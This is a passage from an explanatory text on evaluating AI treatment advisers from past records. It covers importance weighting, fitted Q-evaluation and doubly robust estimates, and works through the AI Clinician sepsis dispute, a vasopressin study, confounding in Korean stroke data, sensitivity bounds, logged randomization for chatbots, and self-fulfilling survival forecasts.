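(5 × 144 + 0 × 456) / 1,000 = 72%.

The same calculation for "always A" gives 57%. In general, the weight is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment, divided by the probability that the doctors would choose it. This method, called importance weighting, also works for policies that mix treatments. A policy that gave B to a random half of patients would have weights of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A, and an estimated recovery rate of 64.5%.

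So far, the weights have only reproduced the recovery rate among patients who received B. They become useful when some patients are more likely than others to receive B. Suppose half the patients were mildly ill and half were severely ill, and doctors gave B mostly to the mild cases.

| Illness | Recovered with A | Recovered with B | Chance of receiving B | Weight for each B patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
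| Mild | 272 of 340 | 128 of 160 | 32% | 3.125 |
| Severe | 184 of 460 | 16 of 40 | 8% | 12.5 |
| All | 456 of 800 | 144 of 200 | 20% | |

The estimate for "always B" is now (3.125 × 128 + 12.5 × 16)/1,000 = 60%. The estimate for "always A" is also 60%, because 80% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases recover with either treatment. B's apparent 15-point advantage came entirely from which patients received it.

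As in the job-training studies, the calculation requires overlap (doctors must have given B to some patients of each kind) and records of every confounder. If nobody had written down how ill the patients were, the evaluator would have calculated 72% and seen no sign of a problem. An evaluator can use sensitivity analysis to bound the error from a hidden confounder, but only by assuming how strong that confounder might be.

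Weighting also reduces the amount of information in the data. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If 200 patients each have a weight of 5, the effective sample size is 1,000²/5,000 = 200. With the unequal weights in the table, it falls to 128 because the 40 severely ill patients who received B account for half of the total weight.

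Off-policy evaluation is most reliable when a computer made the original choices at random and recorded the probabilities, because the weights are then exact and there is no hidden confounding. Hospitals have to estimate these probabilities from what their doctors did, but an AI adviser that sometimes varies its recommendations at random could record them.

### From one decision to thirteen

A sepsis patient's record contains a series of states and treatments. The probability of a particular history is the probability of the starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability that the doctor chooses that treatment and the probability that the patient responds in that way. A new policy changes only the doctor's part. When the evaluator divides the probability under the new policy by the probability under the old one, the patient's part cancels out. The weight for a whole history is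 therefore the product of the weights at each step:

w = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T.

The method's main advantage is that the evaluator doesn't need to know how sepsis develops. Its disadvantage is that the product soon becomes either zero or enormous. A policy that always recommends one treatment gives zero weight to any history in which the doctors chose a different one even once.

Gottesman and colleagues had records of 19,275 sepsis patients, with an average of 13 four-hour steps. Suppose every history had 13 steps, and the doctors had an even chance of agreeing with the policy at each one. The expected number of histories that match throughout is

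19,275 × (1/2)¹³ = 19,275 / 8,192 ≈ 2.4.

Each matching patient would have a weight of 8,192. If two patients match and both survive, the estimated survival rate is 2 × 8,192/19,275 = 85%. If three match and all survive, it is 127%, which is impossible. There is also about a 10% chance that nobody matches and the estimate is zero.

The number of matching histories rises quickly if the new policy is closer to what the doctors already do.

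| Agreement at each step | Histories expected to match at all 13 steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 70% | 187 |
| 80% | 1,060 |
| 90% | 4,900 |

The delay before the outcome makes the problem worse. In diabetes, a patient's blood sugar after each dose gives some information about that dose, so an evaluator can learn about early decisions even if doctors later depart from the policy. In these sepsis studies, the only reward comes at the end, so the evaluator has to find whole sequences of treatment decisions that match the policy.

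### Three ways to steady the estimate

**Weighted importance sampling** divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded outcomes. But if only two patients match, the estimate is just the average of their results. The method is biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the number of matching histories grows.

Komorowski and colleagues used this method for the AI Clinician. They evaluated a version of the policy that chose the recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the others 1% of the time, so that histories with a mismatch would keep some weight. That weight can still be very small. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 treatments, and the doctors were equally likely to give the recommended treatment and the one they chose, a single mismatch reduces a history's weight by a factor of about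 2,400.

**Fitted Q-evaluation** replaces the weights with a model of outcomes. Q(s, a) is the expected result for a patient in state s who receives treatment a now and follows the new policy afterwards. The evaluator works backwards from the end of the stay, where the result is known, and uses the model's predictions for each step as the outcomes for the step before. Leaving out the discount for later results, the rule is

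Q(s, a) = reward now + average of Q(next state, treatment the new policy would choose there).

The estimate then uses every recorded step, including those from patients whose doctors later departed from the policy. However, an error at one step carries over to earlier steps. Errors are most likely where doctors rarely gave the recommended treatment, because the model has few examples to learn from. A policy that picks the treatment with the highest predicted value will also tend to pick treatments whose value the model has overestimated.

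**Doubly robust estimators** start from the model's prediction and use the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over all patients of

predicted result under the new policy + w × (actual result − predicted result for the treatment given).

In the earlier example, suppose the model leaves out severity and predicts a 72% recovery rate with B for everyone. Among patients who received B, 12.8 more mild cases recovered than predicted, and 12.8 fewer severe cases did. With the correct weights, the correction is (3.125 × 12.8 − 12.5 × 12.8)/1,000 = −12 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to the correct 60%. If the weights are wrong but the model correctly predicts 80% for mild cases and 40% for severe ones, the correction is zero and the estimate is still 60%. If both the weights and the model leave out severity, the estimate stays at 72%.

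When treatment involves a series of decisions, the evaluator makes this correction at each step. All three methods require overlap and records of every confounder, and each has a further requirement.

| Method | What else has to be right |
|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | The probabilities of the doctors' choices, with enough matching histories |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | The model of how results depend on the patient's state and treatment |
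| Doubly robust | Either the probabilities or the model |

### Tests on the Boston records

Gottesman and colleagues tested such methods on sepsis data from the same Boston hospital. Three of the AI Clinician's developers worked on the study, which came out several months before the AI Clinician paper. The researchers randomly split the data 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of the patients and estimating its value on the rest.

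Estimators that did not divide by the sum of the weights gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A model-based estimate varied much less but was far too high. It was about 70 for the learned policy, when a value of 50 would mean that nobody died. A value of 70 would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in about half the usual time.

The learned policy scored higher than the doctors on a weighted doubly robust estimator, but some of the model's overestimation carried over into that score. The advantage disappeared when the researchers used weighted importance sampling without a model. By that measure, the best policy was to give no one fluids or vasopressors. Only patients who had received neither treatment counted towards that policy's score, and they were mostly the least ill. The weights could not correct for this, because the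 records contained almost no very ill patients who had received neither.

In each split, the researchers tested the policy on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a history that matched the learned policy throughout. Gottesman and colleagues called this number the effective sample size, but by the formula above the true figure can be no larger. The matching patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short history is much easier to match. Even a policy of always making the doctors' most common choice in each state matched only 167 patients.

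The recommendations were unstable too. The researchers clustered patients into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times with different random starts for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. Choosing uniformly at random among 25 treatments would give 4%. A hospital that adopted one of these policies would have followed advice that depended largely on the random start of the clustering.

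Some of the advice was also clinically strange. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm gave a higher value to treatments that doctors had hardly ever tried on them.

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) concludes that old records are better for refining what doctors already do than for discovering new treatments. This is because a policy that agrees with doctors 90% of the time leaves thousands of histories to learn from, as the table of agreement rates shows. But such a policy also has less room to improve on the doctors' decisions.

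### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a graph in the AI Clinician paper showed a policy of giving no drugs outscoring the doctors in most of the 500 models its developers had built. They argued that the flaw behind this result also raised the AI Clinician's score. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but has almost no weight in the AI Clinician's score if the AI would have recommended something else. The AI can therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases.

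They also objected to the four-hour steps. Vasopressors act almost immediately, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover on the drug within one step. The average for that step may look normal, so the software could learn to give vasopressors to people with normal blood pressure. When they tried to reproduce the method with 5,366 patients and hourly steps, the system recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of low blood pressure.

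The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the score for the no-drug policy was misleading because it came only from the healthiest patients. But they said this could not explain the AI Clinician's score, since the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also noted that one patient's chart proves little, and that Jeter and colleagues had built a different model using data from a much smaller group of patients, all of whom had received both drugs.

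These objections to the attempted reproduction are fair, but they don't show that the score is reliable. A policy can differ greatly from "no drugs" and still lose most of its difficult cases in the weighting. The developers reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. That is useful evidence of overlap at a single step, but if agreement were only 5% at each step, just one patient history in 8,000 would match the policy for three steps in a row.

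Komorowski and colleagues also used their model to simulate patients under the doctors' policy. It predicted a mortality rate of 22.47%, almost exactly the 22.5% in the data. This shows the model can reproduce the care it learned from, but the disputed prediction was about care those patients had not received.

Jeter and colleagues wanted the system to earn rewards for keeping blood pressure up, which would have provided faster feedback. The developers' strongest reply was that treatments in earlier trials had improved short-term measures such as blood pressure and urine output without improving survival, and had sometimes made survival worse. Using a faster measure makes evaluation easier but can reward the wrong treatment. Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician should not yet be treating patients, and its developers described it as "nowhere near ready".

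Later estimators did not remove the basic problem. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran 17,550 evaluations of ten policies on the Boston data, varying the reward, patient group and performance measure. The best policy changed with the reward and the measure. On a scale where zero is the best possible score, the doctors scored −4.39, while a doubly robust estimator gave −0.19 to a policy of giving every patient the maximum dose of both drugs. Luo and colleagues suggest that the estimated probabilities and the outcome model were both wrong, in which case being doubly robust offers no protection. They recommend always including obviously bad policies in the comparison, as a kind of placebo test.

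### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), a 2025 study, addressed a narrower question. Doctors usually start with a vasopressor called norepinephrine and may later add a second, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a system on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to decide each hour whether to add vasopressin, then tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The system had two possible actions instead of 25, and the reward combined survival with faster measures such as blood pressure.

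The rule would have started vasopressin in more patients than doctors did (87% versus 31%) and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. The rule scored 31 points higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling (95% interval 15 to 52). The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the rule, after adjustment for measured differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

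This is better evidence than the AI Clinician's dose graph, because the researchers adjusted for changes in each patient's condition over time and found similar results in several sets of hospitals. They also tested simple rules, such as starting vasopressin whenever norepinephrine passed a certain dose, which were associated with higher mortality.

But the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. When they gave later results somewhat less weight, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. The rule also differed greatly from what doctors did. Of the patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who received it at some point, only 14% started it in the recommended hour.

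Hidden differences between patients could also explain the finding. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. To account for the whole estimate, a hidden factor would have to be associated with both treatment and death by a risk ratio of about 1.46, which is modest for patients this ill. The researchers also checked whether following the rule was associated with deaths falling in odd or even time periods, which the rule could not affect. They found no clear association, but the interval, from 0.94 to 1.44, was wide enough to include a false effect as large as the one they reported for mortality.

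*ABC’S of AI*, a guide that teaches clinicians to read such studies, uses OVISS as its example and describes the result as the projected reduction in deaths if the model had guided treatment. That reading is correct only if the adjustment removed every important difference between patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues say the rule needs randomized trials before doctors use it.

### Work in 2026

Researchers have since applied similar methods to other treatments and newer models. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied steroid doses in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*. They used a more recent version of the Boston database, tested the policy on patients from other hospitals, and allowed one decision every 24 hours. With fewer decisions, the policy has fewer chances to differ from what the doctors did, so more patient histories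 can match it, but a daily decision would be far too slow for vasopressors.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with estimates of each treatment's value. The system addresses an older problem by giving every treatment an explicit probability, which makes importance weights easy to calculate. On Boston patients kept out of the training data, a doubly robust estimator estimated that the policy would score 0.214 higher than the doctors on the study's reward scale (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), and fitted Q-evaluation agreed. This agreement is reassuring about some kinds of modelling error, but if a confounder were missing from the records, both methods would be wrong in the same direction, as in the example where neither the weights nor the model took account of severity.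 The study also used the older Boston records, which end in 2012.

Other recent work is more cautious. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) says the central problem is that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons the record only partly captures. It argues that systems need stronger evidence when their actions are more immediate and harder to reverse. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) uses a sepsis simulator built from the Boston records to examine treatments with too little data behind them, and warns that scores on such a benchmark "are not clinical evidence".

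### Two trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

Two large randomized trials tested the general direction that the AI Clinician favoured. The American trial, CLOVERS, assigned 1,563 patients to receive either less fluid and earlier vasopressors or more fluid first (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023, *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension*). Over 24 hours, the first group received about 2.1 litres less fluid, and 59% of them received vasopressors, compared with 37% of the second group. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before going home. This difference could easily be due to chance (95% interval from 4.4 percentage points fewer deaths to 2.6 more), and the trial stopped early because it was unlikely to show a benefit.

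The second trial, ARISE FLUIDS, compared early vasopressors with more fluid in 51 hospitals in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026), published in June, reports results for 963 patients. The median patient in each group spent 76 of the first 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs was less common in the group that received vasopressors early (0.6%) than in the group that received more fluid (5.0%). MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors* reports that survival at 90 days was similar and quotes one of the trial's leaders as saying that doctors can use either approach. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference in deaths.

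Neither trial tested the AI Clinician. Its advice differed from patient to patient and changed every four hours, whereas the trials compared two general strategies during the first day. An average effect near zero could hide benefits for some patients and harm to others, as it seems to have done with the business adviser in Kenya. In CLOVERS, the death rate among patients on dialysis for kidney failure was 20 percentage points lower with less fluid. But this subgroup had only 73 patients, the confidence interval ran from 42 points lower to 1.5 points higher, and the researchers had examined many subgroups.

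The trials make the AI Clinician's score harder to believe. The score implied that mortality would fall by about 14 percentage points, but CLOVERS made large changes in the same two treatments, and its results are hard to reconcile with an average fall of more than 4.4 points. Almost all of the AI Clinician's benefit would therefore have to come from matching treatments to individual patients. That part of its advice depends most on the choice of states and is supported by the fewest matching histories.

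A direct trial could settle whether the estimate was roughly right. By the sample-size formula used for the Kenyan clinics, detecting a fall in mortality from 22% to 8% would take only about 100 patients in each group, before allowing for clustering. A fall from 15% to 13% would be more plausible and would still save many lives, but detecting it would take about 4,700 patients in each group.

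## Stroke treatment advice in a Korean registry: an apparent gain that came from confounding

In the example of treatments A and B, half the patients were mildly ill and half severely ill. An evaluator who didn't know how ill each patient was would estimate a recovery rate of 72% under "always B" and 57% under "always A", when the true rate is 60% for both. An evaluator can correct for severity if it is in the records, but a study of Korean stroke patients suggests that the correction can still fail.

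### The gain and how it shrank

After a stroke caused by a blocked artery, doctors choose among antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins to prevent another one, and guidelines leave some of the choices open. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used the records of 44,894 patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals since April 2018. A reinforcement-learning system learned to recommend one of six options, such as two antiplatelet drugs or an anticoagulant with a statin, soon after the stroke and again at discharge. Its reward depended mainly on the patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead).

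The system often recommended treatments that doctors rarely gave, so importance weighting left an effective sample size of only 94 patients. Rhee relied instead on fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's value with a model of outcomes. The system's policy scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors' (p = 0.048). When the reward also penalized early deterioration, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

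Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from their condition before treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the actual result. The reward was now zero for a patient who did as well as predicted, however mild the stroke. After Rhee did the same for early deterioration, the gain was 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% confidence interval |
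|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Disability and early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| The same, with prognosis removed from disability only | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| The same, with prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 |
| Disability at one year, with prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 |

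One point on the disability scale is worth about 0.167 in these units, so even the gain of 0.0101 is only about 0.06 of a point. The gain also disappeared in the one-year results, which come from 35,744 of the patients, so waiting longer for the outcome had not removed the bias.

### How prognosis entered the score

Sicker patients receive different treatment and also have worse outcomes. If the reward is the outcome alone, it reflects both how ill patients were at the start and how the drugs affected them. Rhee calls this reward-embedded confounding.

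In the A-or-B example, subtracting the prognosis removes B's advantage, even if the evaluator ignores severity from then on. Based on severity alone, 80% of the 160 mild cases who received B should recover (128 people), as should 40% of the 40 severe cases (16 people). That makes 144, the number who did recover. The patients who received A also recovered at the expected rate.

For a fixed policy, an evaluation model that already fully accounted for severity would give the same gain with or without the subtraction. A patient's prognosis on arrival is the same whichever drug the doctor chooses, so subtracting it lowers the learned policy's score and the doctors' score equally. Rhee's evaluation model had 421 facts about each patient, including stroke severity, but the fall in the estimate suggests that it had not used them well enough.

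The fall may have other causes. The system learned a new policy for each reward, so the two scores belong to different policies. The original three-month reward also included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, which Rhee dropped when removing prognosis. The one-year comparison avoids this second problem because neither of its rewards included the penalty or the bonus. It is less clear why the bias favoured the learned policy, since confounding of this kind usually makes intensive treatment look harmful. Rhee argues that the direction reversed because the reward reflected severity, but the experiments don't test that directly.

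An evaluator can also discard a recorded confounder by mistake. A hospital may have severity in its old records but be unable to give it to the AI adviser, perhaps for legal reasons. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) shows that the evaluator must still use such information to calculate how likely the doctors were to choose each treatment. The "always B" policy ignores severity, but its estimated value is correct (60%) only if the weights account for severity.

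### Why a high E-value gave no warning

An E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need to have with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The figure of 1.46 in the vasopressin study was one. If RR is the observed risk ratio, and is above 1, then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For A and B, the risk ratio is 0.72/0.57 = 1.26, which gives an E-value of 1.84. Severity is just strong enough to explain this difference, because mild cases made up 80% of the patients given B and 42.5% of those given A, a ratio of 1.88, and were twice as likely to recover as other cases.

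Rhee's gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally mean that only an extraordinarily strong hidden factor could explain it. But an E-value concerns factors missing from the analysis. Stroke severity was in the records, and an E-value can't show whether a model failed to use recorded data.

The E-value was also non-standard, as Rhee acknowledges. E-values are calculated from risk ratios, but the gain was a difference between policy scores. Rhee therefore divided the gain by its standard error and used the exponential of the result as the risk ratio. That figure grows as the estimate becomes more precise, even if the bias stays the same, so the E-value mostly reflected the low p-value. It was 18, 36 or 302, depending on how Rhee counted repeated training runs.

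### How much the study establishes

The study is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one, because the interval around the final estimate still includes the original gain of 0.0069. The p-values come from 15 evaluations that reused the same patients, so they may overstate how certain the results are. Rhee also tried 14 rewards. The gain of 0.0069 would not remain significant after correcting for that many attempts, though the gain of 0.0101 would.

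Subtracting prognosis can also remove some of the real benefit, because patients' prognoses are correlated with the drugs they get. Rhee added artificial treatment effects to the data and recovered about three-quarters of them. A more cautious calculation gave a possible loss of 27%. When prognosis is subtracted from disability alone, the estimate is 0.0033. Correcting for a 27% loss raises it to about 0.0045, which is still very small.

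A simpler analysis of statins, without reinforcement learning, gave a similar answer. The drugs' apparent benefit fell by 75% after Rhee adjusted for prognosis, and by 90% among patients who had a realistic chance of either receiving or not receiving a statin. Rhee also found no significant reduction in repeat strokes caused by blocked arteries. But these checks use the same registry, so they can share its confounding. In patients with an irregular heartbeat, for example, anticoagulants appeared to increase repeat strokes of all kinds, which Rhee attributes to doctors giving the drugs to sicker patients.

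Rhee is the sole author and works for JLK, a medical AI company. The patient data are not public, and nobody has yet repeated the analysis in another registry. The specialist hospitals in the study already followed guidelines closely, so an AI adviser had little room to improve on their doctors. Rhee describes the subtraction as a stress test and not a cure, since it can remove only the part of prognosis that can be predicted from the records.

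### Bounds for a confounder nobody recorded

If nobody recorded severity, an evaluator can use sensitivity analysis to estimate how wrong the answer could be. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) assume that a hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Γ (gamma). If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

In the A-or-B example, each patient appears to have a 20% chance of receiving B, which is odds of 0.25. If Γ is 2, the true odds lie between 0.125 and 0.5, so the true chance lies between 11% and 33%. Each patient's weight is one divided by that chance, which is between 3 and 9 instead of exactly 5. In general, for an ordinary weight W,

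lowest weight = 1 + (W − 1)/Γ and highest weight = 1 + Γ × (W − 1).

The evaluator then looks for the weights that give B the lowest recovery rate. Of the 200 patients who received B, 56 did not recover. At a weight of 9 each, they represent 504 patients. The weights must add up to 1,000, so the 144 who recovered represent the other 496, and the lowest rate is 49.6%. For the highest rate, the 56 each get a weight of 3 and represent 168 patients, which leaves 832 recoveries, or 83.2%.

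| Γ | Recovery under "always B" | Recovery under "always A" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 57.0% |
| 1.25 | 66.4% to 76.5% | 54.9% to 58.7% |
| 1.5 | 60.8% to 79.5% | 53.2% to 59.9% |
| 2 | 49.6% to 83.2% | 51.3% to 61.3% |
| No limit | 14.4% to 94.4% | 45.6% to 65.6% |

B's whole range is better than A's until Γ reaches 1.54, where the two ranges meet at 60%, the true value for both. *Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026) uses a similar procedure but puts the limit on outcomes instead of treatment odds, and raises it until the range for the effect includes zero. With no limit, the ranges are too wide to be useful, which *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) describes as typical. More patients would not narrow any of these ranges, because the uncertainty doesn't come from chance.

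Choosing Γ is hard. Severity shifts the odds of receiving B by a factor of up to 2.9, yet a Γ of 1.54 is enough to erase B's advantage. This is because the worst case assumes a hidden factor that predicts exactly who will recover, while severity only makes recovery more or less likely. One way to choose Γ is to leave out a recorded factor such as age, see how far the odds move, and ask whether an unrecorded factor could matter as much. A randomized trial can also help, because if its result falls outside the range calculated from the records at some Γ, the hidden confounding must be stronger than that Γ. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) is based on this idea.

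Kallus and Zhou tested their method on hormone therapy after menopause. An observational study had suggested that the therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%, but researchers stopped the parallel trial early because heart disease rose among women taking the hormones. Kallus and Zhou learned treatment rules from 48,458 women in the observational study and scored them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure, with an artificial bonus for treatment whose size they could vary. When the bonus was moderate, rules that assumed no hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody, while rules chosen for their worst-case performance could do better. The worst-case rules did worse than the others when the bonus was large, because they treated too few women.

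A series of decisions makes the ranges much wider. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If a hidden factor distorts the weight by 10% at each of 13 steps, the final weight can be wrong by a factor of 1.1¹³, or about 3.5.

They obtained useful ranges by assuming that hidden information affects only one decision. In their simulated sepsis example, this was whether to give antibiotics on arrival, which an undiagnosed heart condition might influence. They assumed that doctors then followed protocols based on recorded measurements. That assumption is much less plausible for vasopressor doses, which doctors adjust at the bedside for days. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), which applies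 similar bounds to the Boston sepsis records, says that treatment decisions there probably used unrecorded information.

Worst-case reasoning can also guide what an AI system learns. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025), a system that could not see the opponent learned the video game Pong from an expert's games. The expert hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better than they were. A more cautious version assumed the worst about moves the expert had not made, and did better than standard methods in 12 games with hidden information. In medicine, the same caution could lead a system to reject a good treatment because doctors had seldom used it.

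### Proxies and instruments

A range can become a single estimate if the records contain the right extra information. A proxy is a recorded variable that reflects the hidden factor imperfectly. Suppose the proxy is a nurse's note on arrival that classifies severity correctly for 80% of patients. Adjusting for the note lowers the estimate for "always B" only from 72% to 68.8%, because some severe cases are still recorded as mild.

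Using two proxies can give a better estimate. Suppose a blood test is also right 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the nurse's. The evaluator gives each test result a score. Among patients who received B, the average score must equal the actual recovery rate, both for those the nurse called mild and for those the nurse called severe. The scores that meet this requirement are 93.3% for a mild result and 26.7% for a severe one. Half of all patients have each result, so the average score over all patients is 60%, the true value.

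This works only if the nurse's note has no effect of its own on recovery, and if neither the note nor the treatment changes the test result. Both proxies must also reflect the same hidden factor. An evaluator cannot fully check any of these conditions from the records.

An instrument changes which treatment people receive but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose patients see whichever of two doctors is on duty, and one gives B to 30% of patients and the other to 10%. If the rota has nothing to do with how ill patients are, then

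effect of B = difference in recovery rates ÷ difference in the share given B.

Both doctors' patients recover 60% of the time, so the estimated effect is 0/0.2 = 0, without any need to measure severity. This estimate applies only to patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see, and it is valid only if the doctor who uses B less would never give it to a patient if the other doctor would not. Dividing by 0.2 also makes any chance error in the recovery rates five times as large. The New York bail researchers used differences between judges in a similar way.

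Good instruments are hard to find. Rhee tried using each hospital's rate of prescribing anticoagulants as an instrument in 6,458 patients with an irregular heartbeat. The rate strongly predicted who received the drugs, but 10 of 28 patient characteristics also varied significantly with it, and only one or two would by chance alone. Hospitals that prescribed more anticoagulants evidently differed in other ways, so Rhee did not treat the result as causal.

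*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) uses instruments, proxies and limits on hidden confounding within one framework for comparing decision rules. Each approach requires a different assumption, so agreement between them is more reassuring than a good result from one approach.

### Building randomness into the advice

The developer of an AI adviser can avoid most of these assumptions by planning the evaluation in advance. When two recommendations seem about equally good, the system can choose between them at random and record the probability of each. Hidden traits then can't influence the choice, just as in a randomized trial, and this holds however late the results arrive.

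Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, point out that many AI systems already have the randomness needed to estimate causal effects, since a chatbot may give different answers to the same question. The developer needs to record at least one answer the person could have received but did not, and how likely it was compared with the one shown. With that record, each conversation becomes what they call a micro experiment.

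Suppose a chatbot could tell someone with knee pain either to start exercises or to ask for a scan, and it picks at random, choosing exercises 80% of the time. The analyst gives people told to exercise a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and those told to ask for a scan a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The analyst leaves out anyone for whom both possible answers recommended exercise, because chance did not decide their advice. The analyst can then compare the two groups' knees months later without knowing everything that led the chatbot to consider those two answers.

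The comparison measures the effect of the answers as the chatbot writes them. If answers that recommend exercise are also more encouraging, the estimate includes the effect of the encouragement. If the chatbot's randomness changes only its wording, both answers will give the same advice, so there will be no difference in advice to compare.

Online services have been able to randomize and log their choices for years. Athey and colleagues cite experiments that randomized the positions of advertisements on Bing and the choice of news stories on Yahoo. But many companies don't record probabilities, because calculating them for a large catalogue takes a lot of computation. For a chatbot, generating a second answer doubles the usage cost of each conversation sampled, although the developer can do this later and for only some conversations. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the developer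 can estimate them by generating more answers with the old model, as long as it is still available.

When outcomes come late, the developer has to keep a record linking each person's advice to their result, which raises privacy concerns, and has to collect results from people who stopped using the service. Someone may also ask for advice many times in a year, and weighting the whole series of answers would leave few matching histories, as it did with sepsis. It would be better to randomize once, at the main decision, and keep later advice consistent with it.

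Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, distinguishes between learning about one policy from data collected under another and having grounds to interpret the result causally. Logged randomization provides those grounds for the effect of the recommendation, but people can still ignore the recommendation, and comparing only those who followed it would bring confounding back.

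The ethical case for randomizing is strongest when nobody knows which option is better. If one option would help 61% of people and the other 60%, an even split would help, on average, half a percentage point fewer people than giving everyone the better option. A developer should still tell people about the randomization, especially when the advice is medical, and should not randomize against a recommendation that good evidence already supports.

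But small differences take many cases to detect. By the formula used for the Kenyan clinics, telling 61% from 60% takes about 37,500 people in each group. If only one case in ten involves two near-equal options, the adviser must handle about 750,000 cases. Choosing one option only 10% of the time, instead of half, would raise that to about 2.1 million. The log would still contain no evidence about advice that the adviser would never give, however many cases it handled.

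## Survival forecasts and dropout warnings: predictions that change what they predict

Many AI systems in hospitals and schools predict an outcome, such as whether a patient will survive or a pupil will graduate, without recommending what the doctor or teacher should do. Judging these systems by their accuracy can mislead, because people who act on a forecast may change the outcome. This effect, called performative prediction, can make a harmful forecast look accurate or a helpful one look wrong, even when the records contain every confounder.

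### A harmful forecast that becomes more accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people. The hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing.

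Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them worse forecasts and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, in which radiotherapy has no effect on slow-growing tumours.

| | Alive after six months, when the hospital treats everyone | Alive after six months, when it follows the model |
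|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| All patients | 110 of 200 (55%) | 95 of 200 (47.5%) |

Fifteen more patients die under the new policy, yet the model scores better on the most popular measure of accuracy, the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For a model that makes only two different forecasts, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the better forecast and the share of patients who died after getting the worse one, out of all those who died.

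AUC before = (70/110 + 60/90)/2 ≈ 0.65

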